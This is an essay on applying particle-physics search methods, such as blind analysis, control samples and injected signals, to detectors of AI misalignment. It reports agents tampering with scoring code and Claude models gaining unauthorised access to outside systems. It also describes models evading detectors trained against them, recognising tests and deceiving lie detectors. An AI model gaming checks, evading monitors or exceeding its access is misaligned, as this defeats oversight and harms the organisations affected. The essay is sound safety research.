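An analyst who can see the result while choosing the selection criteria may unintentionally adjust them until the result looks interesting. In a blind analysis, physicists fix all these choices before they look at the data that matter. The CMS physicists who searched for photon pairs used simulated events to choose their selection criteria before they looked at any masses above 500 GeV, and used the same criteria again in 2016.

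Lyons describes a 1979 experiment that appeared to find free quarks. It measured the electric charges on small spheres, and several came out at multiples of a third of the electron's charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez noted that the raw results needed sizeable corrections and suggested analysing future data blind. The group published no further papers on the work.

Developers make similar choices when they pick a layer, a prompt or a threshold. In some of the experiments described earlier, researchers chose the best probe or activations using the same data they reported results on, which inflates those results. Developers can prevent this by settling these choices before they open the test set. Reviewers can work blind too. If a developer mixes flagged transcripts with random unflagged ones, reviewers can't assume that every transcript contains a problem. Their verdicts on the unflagged ones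 also show how often they see misalignment in ordinary behaviour.

If nobody knows in advance what to look for, the analyst can search one part of the data and test the finding on another. The 2025 research blog post *how significant is your anomaly?* recommends this because such searches usually test more hypotheses than the searcher realises. Suppose a developer compares two model versions on 200 topics. Testing each topic at the 1% significance level on half of the transcripts will produce about two false findings. Repeating the test for those topics on the other half leaves only 0.02 on average.

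Splitting the data reduces sensitivity. A difference that would be 4 sigma in all the data is only 2.8 sigma in each half, and has a 48% chance of passing both tests. A single stricter test on all the data, with the same number of false findings, would detect it 61% of the time. But that test requires knowing that there were 200 topics, whereas the split works even if the analyst has lost count. Fresh data are better still, as in the photon search.

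Repeating a test protects only against chance differences. A real but harmless difference between the samples, such as the extra homework questions in the earlier example, will show up in both halves.

### Control samples

Physicists look for errors of this second kind with control samples, which are data where they expect no signal or already know the answer. In the photon search, jets sometimes looked like photons. To measure how often, ATLAS physicists studied events that narrowly failed the photon selection and so contained mostly jets. They also fitted a signal to artificial data that contained only background. Any signal they found had to come from a flaw in their description of the background, and they accepted a description only if this false signal was less than a fifth of the statistical uncertainty.

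For a misalignment detector, a control sample would consist of harmless transcripts that differ from the training data in a known way. MOOD's Swahili conversations are one example. Others could involve a new tool, an unusual profession or a model that has had harmless fine-tuning. A high false-alarm rate on any of them shows that the detector is responding to something other than misalignment. The developer can only check the differences they think of, so an unexpected harmless change can still cause many false alarms.

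### Injecting artificial signals

Physicists use control samples to measure false alarms. To measure recall, they inject artificial signals, as ATLAS and CMS did in the searches described earlier. They vary a signal's strength to learn how strong it must be for the search to find it. Vami reports that, for a signal with six prongs in each jet, the CMS search could make a 5-sigma discovery with 6.4 times less signal than a search with no selection would need.

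An AI developer can test its reviewers as well as its detector by mixing transcripts from model organisms into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers. If the detector flags 45 out of 100 injected transcripts and reviewers recognise 36 of those, recall for the whole process is 36%. With only 100 injections, the true figure could be from about 27% to 46%. The developer also has to label the injected transcripts in its records so that nobody later mistakes them for real incidents or trains on them as ordinary cases.

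Injection measures recall only for what was injected. The CMS selection tuned to two-prong jets would have passed a test with two-prong signals, and the guard model would have passed a test with familiar harmful chats, even though both missed other cases. Traces of the training recipe can also distort the result, even when the injected failure is the right one. The test is more informative if a separate team creates new kinds of failure and keeps them secret from the detector's builders, but that team can only create failures it can think of.

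This limits what a developer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose reviewers find no misaligned transcripts in a month. If $N$ cases of some failure occurred and the whole process catches a share $r$ of them, the chance of finding none is about $e^{-rN}$. This chance is below 5% when $rN$ is greater than 3, so the developer can rule out more than about $3/r$ cases at the usual 5% level.

With a recall of 36%, a month without findings means there were no more than about eight cases among the 30 million transcripts. With a recall of 0.6%, like the guard model's on false reports about functions, there could have been 500. Similarly, when the five CMS methods found no new particle, the collaboration published separate limits for several simulated signals, with between two and six prongs in each jet. For a failure that nobody has simulated or observed, the recall $r$ is unknown and may be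 close to zero, so a month without findings sets no useful limit on the number of cases.

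## How far the collider comparison holds

Particle physicists have long searched for signals that no theory describes correctly, so an AI developer might expect their methods to work on unknown kinds of misalignment too. That expectation depends on five premises:

1. The hypothesised failures are close to the true one.
2. Developers can model or sample ordinary behaviour cleanly.
3. The failure happens often enough for statistics to pick it up.
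4. The signal doesn't change in response to the detector.
5. Misses and false alarms cost about the same in both fields.

It also takes for granted that the methods have worked in physics.

### The record of general collider searches

No signal-agnostic search at the Large Hadron Collider has found a new particle. Amram and colleagues confirm this for the machine-learning searches up to May 2026. Older general searches sort collisions into hundreds or thousands of categories by the particles they produce, then compare each category with a simulation. Physicists first ran them at the earlier Tevatron and HERA colliders, and CMS continued the approach with *MUSiC* (2020). *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) reports that no search at the collider, general or dedicated, has found a deviation from the Standard Model above 5 sigma.

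One version of CATHODE found the largest excess in the five-method CMS search, 2.9 sigma at a mass of 2.3 TeV. Vami lists 2.6 sigma for QUAK at 4.7 TeV and 2.3 sigma for the autoencoder at 4.9 TeV. The other version of CATHODE also peaked at 2.3 TeV, but the two versions work almost identically, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Chance easily produces excesses of this size. Chekanov and Weik simulated sets of 28 mass spectra that contained only background and scanned them for bumps. A local excess of 5 sigma somewhere in the 28 had a global significance of only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma, and with 280 spectra this fell to about 1.5. An excess of 4.5 sigma in 28 spectra had a global significance of about 1 sigma, roughly a one-in-six chance. ATLAS and CMS have studied far more than 28 spectra without reporting an excess that large, so the published record may contain fewer large excesses than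 chance alone would produce. Chekanov and Weik suggest that correlations between spectra, which their simulation ignores, or the allowance for instrument errors could explain this.

Experiments have found particles without a good theory before. Koberinski's *Searching high and low* describes a period from the 1940s to the early 1960s when experimental results usually came first and theorists then tried to make sense of them. But the Standard Model predicted every new particle found since the late 1970s.

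The newer methods may have had nothing to find, so this record doesn't show that they fail. Koberinski argues that physicists no longer have good reason to expect new particles even at energies several orders of magnitude higher. The searches have recovered the top quark and many injected signals, so they do work in some cases. But they haven't yet found a real signal that nobody had already described, and an AI developer would want a detector that can do that.

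A null result can become useful later. *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection* (2025), an ATLAS search in collisions that produce several electrons or muons, reports limits that don't assume a particular theory, so physicists can use them to test theories that are proposed afterward. An AI developer who keeps transcripts can similarly search them again whenever somebody describes a new failure.

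### Whether the hypotheses are close to the truth

Physicists had the right theory when they looked for the top quark and the Higgs boson, but their theories have been a poor guide since. According to Koberinski, they expected more new particles at energies close to the Higgs because its mass seemed to indicate where the Standard Model would stop working, and because theories such as supersymmetry predicted particles in that range. None has appeared. Caron and colleagues showed that a mixture of theories could catch signals outside the mixture, but those signals came from other theories. Nobody knows whether a real new particle would resemble any of them.

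AI developers may be in a better position, because they do discover real failures and can use them to correct the list. *Misalignment classifiers* mentions agents that tampered with the code that scored their work instead of improving their solutions. The agents could say afterwards that this violated the specification, so there is little doubt how to label it. A developer can add such a case to the training pool the same week it is found.

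But the list improves only for failures that somebody notices. If a model successfully deceives its developers, they learn nothing from that failure, so experience could make the hypotheses more accurate for clumsy failures but leave them as speculative as before for careful ones.

Developers can partly test whether the list is close enough by leaving known failures out of training. But in the MOOD benchmark, the guard models' recall on held-out failures ranged from 0% to 83%, so developers can infer very little about the next failure from past results.

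### Whether ordinary behaviour is clean

Physicists know their background less well than the comparison suggests. According to Amram and colleagues, simulations are accurate enough for some kinds of collision but not for many that involve the strong nuclear force, so physicists estimate those backgrounds from data. They don't yet know whether they can do this well enough for many measurements at once.

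Amram and colleagues recommend testing the whole sample when there is an accurate reference, classification without labels when there is only an approximate one, and outlier detection when neither method is possible. AI developers rarely have an accurate reference for next month's conversations, so they will often end up using outlier detection, whose results depend on how they represent the data. Running two model versions on the same prompts gives a better reference, but only for those prompts.

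The ordinary data may also contain the failure. In the earlier sycophancy example, comparing two model versions can reveal the 1,000 extra cases in a million conversations, but the other 20,000 count as normal. Physicists who train on real collisions can usually ignore this problem because any signal in their data is very rare.

Misalignment is also harder to label than collisions. A simulated collision either contains the new particle or doesn't, but *Misalignment classifiers* points out that intentional misalignment is a property of the relationship between a transcript and the agent that produced it. An agent that fails a test of dangerous abilities by mistake could produce the same transcript as one that fails on purpose.

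Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In a properly isolated test, the exercise might have called for much the same commands.

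People have also disagreed about what to call these cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a critic's complaint that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, and later walked the letter back. A detector trained on these four transcripts would learn whichever label its developer chose.

Developers can avoid some of this by detecting acts and leaving a reviewer to judge intent. Unauthorised access to a real system warrants an alarm whatever the model was trying to do. This approach works less well for deception and deliberate underperformance, where intent distinguishes the failure from a mistake.

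### Whether the failure happens often enough

Anthropic's search for these incidents also shows how rare a serious failure can be. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

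Four cases in 481 million is one in 120 million. The 100-dimensional example uses a chi-square test to compare the average transcripts of two model versions. Detecting a one-in-120-million failure with this test would require more than 100 quadrillion transcripts from each version. Anthropic's scan succeeded because it targeted something specific.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. If the scan caught only 47% of such incidents, it would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. At that rate, it could also have missed up to four other incidents, since the chance of missing all of them would still be above 5%. The result also doesn't show whether the scan can detect failures that don't involve the internet.

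AI developers have an advantage over physicists because a single transcript can be enough to show that a model did something seriously wrong, while a single collision almost never proves that a new particle exists. The developer can then put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and measure how often the failure recurs. So statistics can be useful even for failures that are rare in deployment, provided that somebody finds the first case and the model behaves the same way in the reruns.

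### A signal that responds to the detector

Unlike a new particle's behavior, an AI model's behavior can change when researchers build a better detector. Training against the detector can teach the model to avoid setting it off, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything.

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott explains the risk with an example. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models with ideas from the list, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 of each pass. A model that passes therefore has even odds of being aligned, up from 1:9 before the test.

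A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another idea gets the full benefit of the test. About 18% of models pass, so getting one that passes takes between five and six training runs on average, and that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The developer could instead change the training objective to penalize failing the test. In MacDermott's example, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably make that change, so the final model will pass but still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott acknowledges that this figure doesn't follow strictly from the setup, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would alter training. But the 50% figure no longer applies, because it depends on the developer choosing among models trained without the test.

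As an analogy for the difference, suppose Alice wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. She asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob has the same goal but announces the phrase and the prize on a poster in advance, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

Discarding models that fail also has problems. In a comment on the post, one reader objects that alignment ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so the chance that the final model is aligned is still only 10%. The number of earlier failures is therefore important evidence. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the third passes after two failures, its chance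 is only about 1%.

The result also depends on how good the test is. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises a model's chance of being aligned to just 2%. Another comment suggests combining several independent detectors. A model that passed two independent tests, each as good as the one in the main example, would have a 90% chance of being aligned. But detectors trained on the same model organisms probably miss many of the same failures, so the real gain would be smaller.

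MacDermott concludes that developers should use misalignment detectors for validation and never for training. Others think that is too strict. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment, and argues that developers should train on some of these measures and hold others back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and notes that current models are fairly well aligned in some important respects.

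Experiments support a position between these two. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector made some models honest, while others kept deceiving without being caught. Honesty was more likely when the detector had high recall and when training kept the model close to its starting point. Developers have a reason to choose a strict threshold because it reduces false alarms, but it also lowers recall and makes evasion more likely.

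A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, even if it was never trained against that test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, because such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to game them.

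Physics helps least with this premise of the five. Physicists can inject a signal, measure the recall and rely on that figure until their instruments change, but a developer's recall figure may stop being valid as soon as the detector influences training. The best available protection is to keep at least one detector out of training and to use it rarely when choosing between models.

### What a miss costs

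Physicists who miss a particle lose time and may also lose data, since CMS can never recover a collision that its trigger rejected, but nobody outside the field suffers. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August. A seven-month delay would hardly matter to a particle search, but this incident involved another organisation's system.

Different costs change the threshold, but not the ranking of cases for a given failure. If a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$, the cheapest rule is to flag a case when

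$$L(z) > \frac{c_F}{c_M}\cdot\frac{P(\text{ordinary})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Suppose one transcript in 100,000 is misaligned. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 100,000 before a flag is worthwhile. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, a ratio of 10 is enough.

The premise is false, but the methods don't depend on it. However, the formula assumes that an alarm arrives in time to prevent the harm. If an action is irreversible, the detector has to block it before anyone can review it, so every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

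### A null result for AI models

The closest AI equivalent of a null result in physics is a developer's claim to have looked for serious misalignment and found none. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* calls unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive "very unlikely". It supports this with experience from earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the company's own alignment assessment.

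METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

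Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change. In March, METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was, partly because the model might have recognised the tests.

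The doubt about detection limits how much a clean assessment can show. Suppose an assessment would find nothing serious in a safe model 95% of the time. If it would also find nothing serious in a dangerous model 10% of the time, a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by 9.5. If it would miss the danger 90% of the time, a clean result raises the odds by only about 6%. Physicists can estimate how often a search would miss a signal by injecting simulated signals, at least for the kinds they can simulate, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often an assessment would miss unknown misalignment.

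METR's agreement that the risk was low therefore gives little support to the detectors. That agreement depends mostly on what the models couldn't yet do, so it will weaken as models become more capable.
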